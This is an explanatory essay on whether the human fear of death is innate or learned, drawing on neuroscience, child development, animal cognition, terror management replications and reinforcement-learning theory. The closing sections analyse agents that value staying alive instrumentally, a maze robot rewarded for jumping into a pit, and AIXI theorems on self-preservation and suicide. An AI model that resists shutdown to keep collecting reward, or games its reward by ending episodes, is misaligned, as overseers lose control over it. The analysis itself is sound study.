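A simpler reason to doubt that evolution punishes dying itself is that the punishment would come too late to teach the animal anything. Neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory, argues that evolution therefore had to reward earlier events, including some with no immediate use. Young squirrels pay attention to acorns, and beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks. Neither has to know how the habit will help it through the winter.

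The lack of feedback does not rule out a built-in fear of death. A person can think about dying thousands of times and survive, and inherited circuitry could in principle punish the thought each time. This fits Byrnes's view that reward in the brain depends on both what an animal is thinking and what is happening to it.

The lack of feedback makes the thought of death harder to find. When a child expects something sweet and then tastes it, the taste confirms which of her thoughts were about sweetness, but no later signal confirms that a thought was about death. A circuit meant to punish thoughts of death would have to detect them without a single correct example to learn from.

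### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Turner's argument, if accepted, would also support many false conclusions. In October 2022 he published a long critique of shard theory, which Turner was developing with the computer scientist Quintin Pope. According to shard theory, people learn most of their values from experience, starting from fairly simple inherited rewards. Miller considered this close to the old idea that the mind is a blank slate.

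Turner and Pope wrote that genes cannot "scan" a brain to find the concept of death. Miller replied that genes never scan anything. A genetic variant builds a slightly different spine or retina, and the variant spreads if the new version works better. Nobody can fully explain how genes build a hand, but that is no reason to doubt that they do. He thought Turner and Pope's argument about death showed the same failure of imagination.

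One participant in the discussion thought that Miller had mistaken a claim about development for a claim about evolution. Selection can favour people who avoid dying, but that leaves open what it changes in their brains. Babies have a blink reflex from birth, even though they had no use for it in the womb. But they show no fear of death in the abstract, just as they show no desire for banknotes.

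This seems to me the right answer to the comparison with the retina. Growing nerve fibres follow chemical signals that are in much the same places in every embryo. A fibre meant to reach the cells that represent death would have no such signal to follow, because experience determines which cells those are. Miller is right that our ignorance of the mechanism proves nothing, but Turner's objection rests on this specific obstacle.

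They were also talking about different things. Miller's examples included jumping spiders, which have extra eyes for spotting predators behind them, and prey animals with eyes on the sides of their heads. He said that such features encode a fear of death in a functional sense, and that he did not mean a conscious understanding of death. Turner had never doubted that evolution produces defences like these.

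Turner thought that such examples could also mislead. He imagined a pond with a dangerous undercurrent and no visible sign of it. Adult frogs might learn where it is, but evolution might have no way to make them fear it, because an inherited detector would have nothing to detect. A biologist studying the frogs would notice all their well-designed fears but probably not the missing one. Any list of successful adaptations could have the same bias.

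### What heritability can and cannot show

Miller's other evidence came from studies of twins and families. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined 2,748 twin publications covering 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Miller also cited a figure of about 40 per cent for personality traits, including neuroticism, which he connected with how much people value safety.

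He argued that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as people gain experience. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

Byrnes had expected something like that. People with different inherited rewards enjoy different things, but they need time to find them. He imagined a girl called Alice whose temperament would make authoritarian politics appealing. If she has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for it, she won't hold such views as a child, but she may well hold them later, after meeting more people and reading more books. Pope likewise said his theory was about how genes influence values, and guessed that genes explain around half of the variation.

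Other examples show how little we can learn about the mechanism from heritability. Turner noted that mathematical ability is heritable, although evolution could not have selected for algebra because our ancestors had none. Playing basketball is probably heritable too, largely because height is. Having two feet has a heritability close to zero, even though genes build the feet, because nearly everyone with fewer than two lost one through an accident or another non-genetic cause.

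If everyone inherited an identical fear of death, its heritability would be close to zero, because genetic differences would explain none of the variation in it. But its heritability could be high even if people learned the fear entirely from experience, because some people are born more anxious and would learn it more easily. A twin study therefore couldn't settle whether the fear of death is innate or learned.

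A reader of Turner's essay suggested a better test: looking for genes with isolated effects. Pain comes close to passing, since mutations that disable the Nav1.7 channel abolish pain and do little else. No known mutation does the same for the fear of death, leaving people afraid of heights, snakes and suffocation but indifferent to dying. S.M.'s disease is also genetic, but it took away her fear of snakes and haunted houses along with her fear of guns.

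Miller's most useful point was that evolution relies on things that are always in the environment. Lungs, for example, need air to develop normally, but nobody would say that they learn their structure from it. People in every society die, and their relatives talk about it, so genes could rely on nearly everyone acquiring a concept of death, just as they rely on air. This doesn't explain how the concept becomes connected to fear.

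### Connections through the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks evolution had largely solved this problem before the cortex existed. Early animals had circuits that regulated their bodies, made them look for food and kept them out of danger. When larger brains evolved, their new learning areas received signals from these older circuits about hunger, heartbeat, breathing and the like. Among other things, the learning areas predict these signals. Any concept that helps to predict them is therefore already connected to the body, and genes don't have to locate it.

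Kulveit suggests that anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon. The body reacts even though there is nothing to see. Turner asked how anyone knew that genes had access to abstract concepts. But he conceded that his essay should have said more about the older circuits, and that genes may have more access than he had supposed.

Imagining an attacker shows that a thought can set off an inherited reaction. It doesn't show that people inherit the connection between the two, since everyone who tries the exercise has already learned what weapons do. S.M. had learned this too, yet a real gun did not frighten her, so the connection seems to depend on particular parts of the brain, probably including the amygdala. But Kulveit's argument requires only an inherited tendency to learn such connections easily, and Turner's premises don't rule that out.

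### Imprinting and other rough detectors

Cannell described a related mechanism he called proxy matching. His main example is *imprinting*. A newly hatched chick tends to follow a large moving object that stays nearby, and soon becomes attached to that particular object. In Cannell's account, an inherited detector responds to almost anything large that moves and stays close. Normally only a parent fits this description. While the detector directs the chick's attention to its mother, the learning part of the brain forms a detailed picture of her, and this picture gradually takes over from the detector.

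The genes need only supply a cue that distinguishes the mother from everything else the chick is likely to meet at that age, not a description of what she looks like. As expected, the method fails when something else fits the cue, and young birds have imprinted on human beings and even on gliders.

Rough cues can also lead to more abstract concepts in stages. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a computer model that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published in 2012. The model starts with a simple detector for one object making another move. A hand usually causes the movement, so the model learns to recognise hands. People generally look at what their hands are doing, so it can then learn to tell where someone is looking, without a built-in concept of gaze. The model shows that such a sequence can work, but not that babies follow it.

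Turner did not think imprinting solved his problem, because it begins with something the chick can see. He found no plausible candidate for a similar cue for the thought that someone is cheating you.

A cue for death is no easier to find. Genes could supply a detector for the smell of decay, which might teach people to feel disgust at corpses. But a person can be disgusted by a dead rat without thinking about their own death. Other possible cues, such as loud noises or large objects moving fast, are signs of danger, but most of the time nobody dies. Cannell uses these cues to explain particular fears, especially in children too young to understand danger, but he explains the fear of death by the general drive towards empowerment.

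### Byrnes's thought assessors

Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how an inherited reaction could become attached to a learned idea. He proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, which he calls *thought assessors*. He places them mostly in the striatum and nearby deep brain areas, which belong to the learning system.

Each assessor learns to predict one signal from the inherited steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One might predict crying, another goosebumps, and another the release of stress hormones. Another assessor predicts whether a thought will turn out to be good or bad overall.

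Salivation is a simple case. When food touches the tongue, inherited circuitry turns on the flow of saliva. The corresponding assessor receives signals from many cells in the cortex, with no built-in information about which are relevant. Each time food arrives, the assessor strengthens its connections from the cells that were active just beforehand. Eventually, reading a menu is enough to make a hungry person's mouth water, although the genome contains nothing about menus.

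The brainstem acts on an assessor's prediction, making the mouth water, unless it has information of its own, in which case it overrides the prediction. When no food has come for a long time, for example, it stops the saliva, and the assessor learns to lower its predictions for similar thoughts.

This arrangement avoids the problem of location. Genes need to build the assessor, the inherited signal and the connection between them, all of which can be in predictable places. They don't need to determine which cortical cells the assessor will come to respond to. Byrnes says that the thought of kittens shivering in the cold rain can bring him close to tears. His genes contain instructions for crying, though presumably nothing about kittens in the rain.

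It also suggests how embarrassment can be innate without an inherited detector for what other people think. In Marblestone's example, a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires and feels ashamed. The brainstem has no concept of a colleague, but an assessor may have learned from years of other people's reactions which situations lead to an inherited signal of social displeasure.

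Two findings give the theory some indirect support, though neither shows that people have thought assessors. Marblestone reports that fruit flies have around 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the fly's main learning centre, as one would expect if a brain trains many predictors separately. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor, so the bird's reward depends on a comparison with a memory.

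### How a child might come to fear the thought "this could kill me"

The following example uses Byrnes's mechanism to show how fear could spread from injuries to the idea of death. The numbers are invented, and a real assessor would have thousands of inputs.

Suppose one assessor predicts the body's alarm, a burst of stress hormones and a racing heart. Pain and suffocation set off this alarm without any learning, and its full strength is 1. The assessor predicts by adding up the weights of whatever the child is perceiving or thinking about. All the weights start at zero. After each event, the assessor takes the actual alarm minus its prediction and adds a quarter of that difference to each weight it used.

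At two, the child touches a hot stove. The sight of the stove and a general representation of his body getting badly hurt are both active in his cortex. The assessor predicts 0 and the alarm is 1, so both weights rise by a quarter of the difference, to 0.25. Later he chokes on a grape. The grape is new, but the representation of bodily harm is active again, so the assessor predicts 0.25. The difference is now 0.75, so both weights rise by about 0.19, which brings the grape to 0.19 and bodily harm to 0.44. After he falls out of a tree, the tree has a weight of 0.14 and bodily harm has 0.58.

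| Event | Prediction | Actual alarm | Weight of the particular cause | Weight of "my body is getting badly hurt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the stove | 0 | 1 | stove: 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chokes on a grape | 0.25 | 1 | grape: 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Falls from a tree | 0.44 | 1 | tree: 0.14 | 0.58 |

The general idea now predicts more alarm than any of the particular causes because it was present every time. If the child sees a fallen power line and his father says it would burn him badly, the assessor predicts an alarm of 0.58, although no power line has ever hurt him. The brainstem has no information of its own about power lines, so it acts on the prediction and speeds up his heart.

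So far he fears being hurt, and the idea of death still has a weight of zero. Suppose he has learned that people can die, and that burning and choking can kill them. His father says that the power line could kill him. He thinks of dying, and a moment later he imagines being burnt. The alarm rises from 0 to 0.58. In Byrnes's model, an assessor also learns from changes in its own predictions. If a thought leads to a more alarming one, the assessor raises the alarm it predicts for the earlier thought. The weight of the idea of death therefore rises by a quarter of 0.58, to about 0.15, and it will rise further if the same sequence recurs.

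The child now reacts to the idea of death itself. He inherited the alarm and the rule for learning, and the rest came from a few accidents and a conversation. He didn't have to die to learn this reaction, and his genes didn't have to locate the concept of death. If a plan includes the thought "this could kill me", the alarm also counts against the plan, and he is likely to drop it before reasoning about what he would lose.

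A fear of this kind could also fade. The psychiatrist David Burns says he overcame his fear of heights as a schoolboy by standing at the top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about ten or fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly went away. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem eventually overrode the alarm because nothing was happening, which trained the assessors to stop predicting alarm. If so, someone who often thinks calmly about death for long stretches should gradually become less afraid of it, unless other reasons for wanting to live keep the thought unpleasant.

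If the example is right, the fear should also be strongest when a person imagines burning or choking to death, and weakest when they imagine dying peacefully in their sleep. Many people would indeed choose dying in their sleep over burning or choking. But very few healthy people would agree to die painlessly tonight, and an association with pain does not seem enough to explain how firmly they would refuse. Either the idea of death has become much more frightening than a few accidents would make it, or people also mind losing the life they would otherwise have had.

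### Whether such a fear is innate, and whether it is a means

People who accept this mechanism can still disagree about what to call the result. Richard Ngo complained that people might disagree about whether a given method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. If nearly every child with normal pain and breathing acquires the fear of death, Miller could reasonably call it an adaptation. Turner could reply that the inherited circuitry still contains nothing that detects thoughts of death.

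The difference matters more for people whose training was unusual, such as those who have never felt pain. If the fear depends on training, it should be weaker or take a different form in them, whereas a circuit that recognised the idea of death directly would leave them as frightened as anyone else. Byrnes does not believe that people have a built-in fear of death, but he leaves open that they may inherit a specific disposition to develop one through learning.

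Turner's argument therefore makes it unlikely that genes are linked directly to the idea of death, though the argument's success depends on how well a brain can search for a concept without knowing its location. The argument counts much less against indirect genetic influence, which could be strong enough to make the fear of death almost universal.

Even if the aversion to death is learned, people may want to stay alive for its own sake, not only as a means to other things. A defender of Turner's position said that he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, and that evolution had obviously not prepared him for this. He could see that life with such an arm would be worse. People may well reject death for the same sort of reason. But the boy by the power line learned to dislike the thought of dying without inferring it from his other goals. He doesn't work out what he would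 lose by dying, and he might still dislike the thought if he would lose nothing.

Byrnes doubts that the brain distinguishes deeply between wanting something for itself and wanting it for what it brings, since in his model a thought that the steering system endorses works in much the same way in either case. A brain scan of a frightened adult might therefore not show whether they fear death for itself or for its consequences. The difference should be easier to detect in children, who may begin to mind that they will die only some time after they understand it.

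## Learning what death is, and whether fear follows

To study when children begin to fear their own death, researchers first need to know what children think death is. A three-year-old may call a squashed beetle dead but still expect it to get up. Developmental psychologists therefore divide the adult concept of death into parts and test children's understanding of each separately.

Most researchers divide the concept of death into five parts. *Irreversibility* means that the dead do not come back to life. *Universality* means that all living things die, and *inevitability* means that everyone will die some day. *Cessation* means that the body and mind stop working, so a dead person feels nothing and needs no food. *Causality* means that people die because something in the body breaks down. Researchers who merge universality and inevitability count four parts. The psychologist Virginia Slaughter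 lists seven, adding that death will happen to oneself and that nobody knows exactly when it will come.

Knowing that one will die matters most for the fear of death, but the usual interview with children barely tests for it. Interviewers ask whether all people die, and a child can say yes without thinking of herself.

### What children say about the dead

In *Children's and adults' understanding of death*, Panagiotaki, Hopkins and colleagues asked 14 questions of 93 British children aged 4 to 11 and 43 adults. They asked, for example, whether a dead person could ever come back to life, and whether the dead need the toilet or have dreams. They also asked participants to name something that might make someone die, and to explain why the person would then "really" die. A child's answer did not count as biological if it mentioned only an accident or an illness, and nothing that happens inside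 the body. The table gives the percentage of each age group whose answers were purely biological.

| Part of the concept | 4–5 years | 6–9 years | 10–11 years | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 68 | 74 | 47 | 96 |
| Cessation | 68 | 60 | 38 | 100 |
| Inevitability | 53 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Universality | 42 | 64 | 86 | 93 |
| Causality | 5 | 30 | 52 | 100 |

Most four- and five-year-olds already knew that death is permanent, though hardly any could explain what causes it. Many of the oldest children had added religious or spiritual ideas, such as souls moving into new bodies, to what they knew about biology, so the fall in their percentages does not mean that they had forgotten it. The youngest and oldest groups had only about 20 children each, so a single child shifts these percentages by about five points. Among the 31 children who gave non-biological answers about cessation,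 the most common belief was that the dead could dream, which 29 of them held.

Older research put children's understanding of death much later. *The Development of Children's Understanding of Death* (Hopkins, 2014) recounts a 1948 study in which Maria Nagy analysed what 378 children told her. She concluded that those under five saw death as a departure or a sleep, and that children did not recognise it as universal and inevitable until after nine. Later researchers asked about each part of the concept separately and found earlier understanding. *Children's understanding of death* (Speece and Brent, 1984) reviewed the literature and concluded that most healthy children in modern urban societies understand irreversibility, cessation and universality between the ages of 5 and 7.

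Where children grow up somewhat affects how they understand death. In *British and Pakistani children's understanding of death*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and colleagues (2014) interviewed 188 children aged 4 to 7 in London and in two villages near Karachi. Nearly all the village children said that a dead person could not come back to life, compared with 80 per cent of white British children and 74 per cent of British Muslims. Religion is unlikely to be the main reason, since the village children were Muslim too. They regularly saw animals slaughtered, and many had watched relatives fall ill and die at home. When asked what might make someone die, nearly half of the children in each London group named something violent, such as a shooting or a war, but only two of the 61 village children did.

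The same paper describes a study of the Vezo people of Madagascar by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris. Vezo families take children to funerals and, when a parent dies, have them look at the body. By seven, the children consistently said that mind and body both stop at death. Older children and adults, who had absorbed more of the local belief in ancestral spirits, thought that the dead still remember and know things. In the British study, however, the 60 per cent of children who had lost a relative, usually a grandparent, understood death no better than the rest.

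Children therefore have to learn the concept of death, but they learn it early and in very different places. This supports Geoffrey Miller's point that evolution could have relied on nearly everyone learning it.

### Whether fear rises with understanding

*Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children* (Slaughter and Griffiths, 2007) reports that, among children of the same age and general anxiety, those with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it. The researchers interviewed 90 children aged 4 to 8 about what death is and how much they feared it, and parents reported how anxious their children were in general. If the idea of death is frightening in itself, children should instead become more frightened as they come to understand it.

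Slaughter and Griffiths saw this as some support for the common advice to explain death to young children in biological terms. A child who thinks the dead still breathe and feel has good reason to dread being buried, and the thought of suffocating in a coffin might set off an innate alarm. Learning that the dead feel nothing would then remove the fear of burial without making death itself any more welcome.

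But a correlation cannot show that understanding reduces fear. Parents who talk calmly about death may pass on both their knowledge and their calm. Fear might also make death harder to understand. Child and Family Blog's *How Do Young Children Make Sense of Death?*, which summarises research for parents, reports that among children who have not lost anyone, those who understand death better are less anxious, but that fear makes it harder for bereaved children to reason about death.

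Hennefield and colleagues (2019) interviewed depressed and healthy children aged 3 to 7. The depressed children who had thoughts of suicide understood death better than the other children did. Evidently, understanding death does not guarantee an aversion strong enough to prevent such thoughts. But depression may weaken an aversion that healthy children have, and a child who thinks about death a great deal may learn more about it.

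Of the five possible answers, a built-in fear of death is the least supported by this evidence. It predicts that fear will appear when understanding does, but Slaughter and Griffiths found that children who understood death better feared it less. A defender could reply that a crude concept of death is enough to trigger the fear. Most children know by the age of four or five that death is permanent, so a study that starts at four may miss the start of the fear and record only the later effect of reassuring details. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same children from about the age of two.

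If people had only built-in alarms, learning about death should affect their fear only by changing what they imagine will happen to their bodies. The coffin example shows how this could produce the observed result. If the aversion is copied, frightened children should have frightened parents, whatever the children know. This fits the correlation well enough, but Slaughter and Griffiths controlled only for the children's general anxiety and not for their parents' attitude to death.

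The remaining two answers predict little about four-year-olds. The first says people want to live so they can do other things, but small children rarely plan far enough ahead for death to interrupt their plans. The second says survival becomes an end in itself only after years of being useful for other ends, which should also happen after age four. Evidence from young children therefore doesn't refute either answer or give either much support.

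### What other animals understand

Animals avoided predators long before anyone had a concept of death, so avoiding danger does not require one. Whether some animals have such a concept depends partly on how much the concept has to include.

Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. If an experimenter puts oleic acid on a live ant, the others carry her out too, even while she is moving. Rats bury their dead in response to the smell of decay, and they will also bury an anaesthetised rat or a piece of wood that smells the same. The philosopher Susana Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, uses these cases to distinguish detecting dead animals from understanding what it means to be dead. An animal that understood death would respond to different signs in different ways, and it could find out that it had made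 a mistake.

Monsó thinks that an animal has a minimal concept of death if it expects others of its kind to move, eat or play, and grasps that a dead one does none of these things and never will again. The animal does not need to know that all animals die or that it will die itself. To defend these conditions, she argues that the news that Smith had died would mean the same thing even if people discovered that some of them would live forever.

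In her 2019 paper, Monsó left open which animals meet this standard. She later wrote that the minimal concept is probably very common in the animal kingdom. *A Philosopher Simply Invents Animals' Concept of Death* (Humanize, 2021) was a scornful reply to that claim. Other philosophers set a much higher standard. Bernard Rollin, following Heidegger, required an animal to grasp the possibility of its own non-existence. Monsó objects that Rollin's standard is based on an educated human adult, although we readily say that a five-year-old has some understanding of death.

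Her standard seems reasonable for the question she is asking, but fearing death also requires understanding that one will die oneself. A chimpanzee could know that its dead companion will never get up without knowing that the same will happen to itself. Even if the minimal concept is as common as she believes, that would not show that any other animal dreads its own death.

Monsó also considers why evolution might favour a concept of death. It could help an animal recognise new dangers, or stop a parent from feeding dead young. The physician Ajit Varki, however, has argued that an animal that understood death would have been too frightened to do what survival and reproduction require.

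### Terror management theory

*Terror management theory*, the best-known psychological theory of death, is based on the same assumption as Varki's, that understanding death is terrifying. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They start from the premise that people, like other animals, have an instinct to survive. But only people also know that they must die, and the combination could fill them with paralysing terror. In this account, cultures keep the terror in check by offering people an afterlife, or a nation or family that will outlast them. Self-esteem, which the theory explains as the feeling of being a valuable member of something lasting, also keeps it in check.

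The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will cling more firmly to their culture. In the standard experiment, some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to their bodies when they die. Others write about another topic, such as watching television or visiting the dentist, an example from Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022). After a short distraction, American participants might read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it, then rate both writers. The researchers check whether those who wrote about death favour the patriotic writer more strongly than the others do.

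Early studies reported large effects. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which means the average person who had thought about death would defend their culture more strongly than about 79 per cent of the comparison group.

The published studies may have exaggerated the effect. Most were small, and some small studies of a real effect should find the opposite by chance. But Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, found hardly any published results like that, which suggests that researchers or journals left out disappointing results.

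*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, then repeated a classic 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories. Critics often blame failed replications on the new team's lack of expertise, according to the Center for Open Science's project page. Some laboratories therefore followed instructions that the original researchers had helped to write, while others designed their own version. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval –0.03 to 0.17), and the original researchers' advice made no detectable difference.

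Defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, replied that the team had departed from its own plan by keeping laboratories with fewer than 40 participants per condition. When they excluded those laboratories, the effect appeared where the original researchers had given advice. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, repeated the analysis under many different rules and assumptions to see how much such choices matter. Most versions gave evidence against the effect, according to a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. The defenders' result seems to depend on a particular way of selecting the data.

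Other replications have given the theory little support. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more studies, of 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, in which reminders of death did not make people more patriotic. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested a simpler claim with 3,447 participants in 11 countries and confirmed that reminders of death make death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. But the effect was stronger immediately after the reminder than after a delay, whereas the theory usually holds that people first push such thoughts away and that the thoughts return later.

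The dispute continues. In July 2025 the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared this line of research dead. A week later he published *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, which introduced a reply from Steven Heine.

These replications tested whether reminding people of death makes them defend their culture. They did not measure fear of death itself, and someone could be terrified of dying without reacting to a reminder in this way. Even a successful replication would not have shown that the fear is innate, since a learned fear could have the same effect.

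### Would evolution build a general survival instinct?

The evolutionary psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos Navarrete disputed the theory's first premise in 2006. They argued that natural selection would not produce a general instinct to survive, because a general goal of staying alive doesn't specify what an animal should do. It may need to run from a leopard or spit out a bitter berry, and the right response to one danger may be fatal in another. Selection also favours animals that leave more descendants, and an animal that always put survival first would not fight for a mate or defend its young against a predator.

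They also thought the theory misunderstands anxiety, which is useful because it makes animals respond to danger. An antelope that could soothe itself when it smelled a lion would not live long. Kirkpatrick added that if self-awareness had caused paralysing terror, natural selection would have eliminated self-awareness before people could invent religions to make the terror bearable.

In *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges* (2005), Navarrete and Fessler had already proposed another explanation for why reminders of death might strengthen group loyalty. They argued that people advertise their loyalty because they need allies when facing almost any serious threat, not because they fear death. Joshua Hart (2019), writing in a handbook on terror management theory, agrees that the controversy is about whether death itself matters or is just one threat among many. If the effect is as small as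 the replications suggest, there may be little for either side to explain.

The terror management theorists replied in *On the Compatibility of Terror Management Theory and Perspectives on Human Evolution* (2007) that their theory is consistent with evolutionary biology. They cited more than 300 supporting studies, though that number is weaker evidence for the theory now than it was then.

Kirkpatrick and Navarrete's objection is strong against a single inherited survival mechanism but weaker against a general fear of death that people acquire. In Steven Byrnes's model of learning, a child's separate alarms for pain and suffocation can train a single response to the idea of being killed, without any inherited instinct that covers every danger. Most children learn by about age seven that everyone dies, but they go on playing, and the research on them gives no sign of the terror that both Varki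 and the terror management theorists assume.

### Tibetan monks and the limits of questionnaires

If people fear death because it will destroy the self, those who believe there is no lasting self should have less to fear. Many Buddhists and the philosopher Derek Parfit have drawn this conclusion. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested it by comparing Tibetan monks and nuns at monasteries in India with lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus in India, and Christian and non-religious Americans.

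The monastics' beliefs were as expected. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 how connected they would be to the person they would be in five years, all of them answered zero. Ninety-five per cent said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the prospect of death.

Everyone then completed a questionnaire with 31 statements about why dying in a year's time would frighten them. On the four statements about the destruction of the self, the monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer, had averaged 2.23.

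The team also asked some participants to imagine that they had six months to live and could have the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more. If they refused it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. Seventy-two per cent of the monastics said they would keep the medicine even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years, compared with between 26 and 34 per cent of the Hindus and Americans.

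Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. They remember childhood events as having happened to them, and they can imagine their own future in the same way. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an innate sense of self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Christians and Hindus expect the soul to survive death, but the monastics have given up that hope while still feeling that they have a self to lose.

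A built-in fear could explain why arguments had so little effect, and Nichols and colleagues wonder whether these fears are "too primitive" for a philosophical belief to tame. But a learned fear, such as a phobia of dentists, can also resist argument. The team mentions another possible explanation for the medicine result, which is that the monastics may have thought they could do more good with the time than a stranger could. If so, they wanted to live as a means to doing good.

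The difference also depends on which statements are counted. Across all 31, which also covered matters such as the effect on one's family and punishment after death, the monastics were no more afraid than most of the other groups. Belief in an afterlife seemed to have little effect on the fear of losing the self. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, and Christian and non-religious Americans had similar scores. Such a belief may remove one reason to fear death but add another, the possibility of hell.

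Among the Hindus and Americans, older people were less afraid of losing the self, by 0.03 to 0.04 points for each year of age. Someone of 70 would score more than a point lower than someone of 30. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that people learn to value survival as an end in itself, since that value should grow stronger with every year they hold it. The decline fits the idea that people want to live because of what they still have to do, although people born in different decades may also have learned different attitudes.

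Questionnaires like this one can mislead. A monk who has studied the destruction of the self for years may agree with a statement that mentions it because the idea is familiar. Translators may not find exact equivalents for "self" and "frighten", since languages may divide up persons and feelings differently. People may also answer as they think they should, though monks doing so would presumably have claimed to be calm. The medicine was imaginary, so nobody knows how many participants would have acted as they said.

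People who mind being threatened but don't feel afraid, like S.M., the woman without an amygdala, also score low on a questionnaire about fear. A contented adult may feel little when reading the words "dying one year from now" and still be determined to keep living.

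## Staying alive as a means to other goals

Such determination need not involve fear. A simple calculation shows how even a program that feels nothing can have a reason to keep running.

Suppose an agent earns a reward *r* at every step of its life. After each step it has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and once dead it receives zero for ever. It discounts later reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a point at the next step is worth 0.9 points now. The value of its life, *V*, is the present reward plus the value of the future. The future looks just like the present, so it is also worth *V*. But the agent multiplies it by 0.9 because it comes a step later, and by 0.9 again because there is only a 90 per cent chance of being alive to collect it:

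*V* = *r* + 0.9 × 0.9 × *V*, and therefore *V* = *r* / (1 − 0.81)

Nothing in the agent's reward function refers to death or survival, but the agent still avoids dying. With a reward of +1, its life is worth about 5.3, while dying at once is worth 0. If it could remove the risk of death altogether, its life would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, so it would give up as many as 4.7 points to do so.

With a reward of −1, the agent's life is worth about −5.3. Dying at once is still worth 0, which is now better, so this agent seeks death. Protecting it from death would lower the value of its life to −10.

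The value of safety also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Removing the risk adds only about 0.2 points to the first agent's life with a discount factor of 0.5, but about 91 with a factor of 0.99. If people work at all like this, a toddler who plans only a few hours ahead has little reason to avoid death, however well she understands it.

### Why the zero point matters

Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which option is best for an agent that lives forever, because the agent loses that amount at every step whatever it does. A mortal agent loses it only while alive, so it loses more the longer it lives.

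An agent, again with a discount factor of 0.9, can choose between two jobs. The safe job earns 1 point per step for ever. The dangerous job earns 1.5 points per step but has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent after each step.

| Rewards per step | Value of the safe job | Value of the dangerous job | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 10 | 7.9 | safe job |
| 0.5 and 1 (0.5 less) | 5 | 5.3 | dangerous job |
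| −1 and −0.5 (2 less) | −10 | −2.6 | immediate death, worth 0 |

Every reward in the second row is still positive, but the agent now makes the opposite choice about the risk. If neither job could kill the agent, the job with the higher reward would be worth 5 points more than the other, both before and after the subtraction.

The choice changes because the reward after death stays at zero while all the other rewards change. If the agent also lost half a point at every step after its death, it would go back to the safe job. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not affect the choice, since zero stays zero.

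Programmers sometimes give a simulated robot a small penalty for every step to make it hurry through a maze. If falling into a pit ends the run and the exit is far enough away, the robot may learn to jump into the pit because that ends the penalties sooner.

### What an ideal agent would do

Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proved matching results for idealised agents related to AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI, which no real computer could run, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

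AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. One of its programs might give a 60 per cent chance to one observation and 30 per cent to another, leaving 10 per cent for no observation. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10 per cent as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They show that an agent maximising value would behave exactly as if it faced a 10 per cent chance of entering a death state, which it can never leave and where its reward is always zero.

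Their two main theorems concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. They assume that rewards have upper and lower limits, and that at least one available action has a value other than zero. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes it. This is because certain death is worth exactly zero, while the alternatives are worth more in the first case and less in the second. The theorems cover only certain and immediate death, so they don't apply to a gamble like the dangerous job.

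Martin and colleagues point out that such an agent can respond effectively to the risk of death without explicitly representing death. This avoids the problem Turner raised about human genes, since no inherited circuit would have to detect the concept of death. A person still needs some concept of death to see that an odourless gas would end their plans, but they can learn it the way they learn other things.

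They also tentatively suggest that developers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous too.

AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, so the more danger it survives, the more confident it becomes that there was none. Suppose an agent initially thinks it equally likely that its world is safe and that its world has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it should put the probability of the dangerous world at about 11 per cent, and after 50 steps at about 0.5 per cent. This happens even if the world is dangerous, because only dying could correct the agent's estimate.

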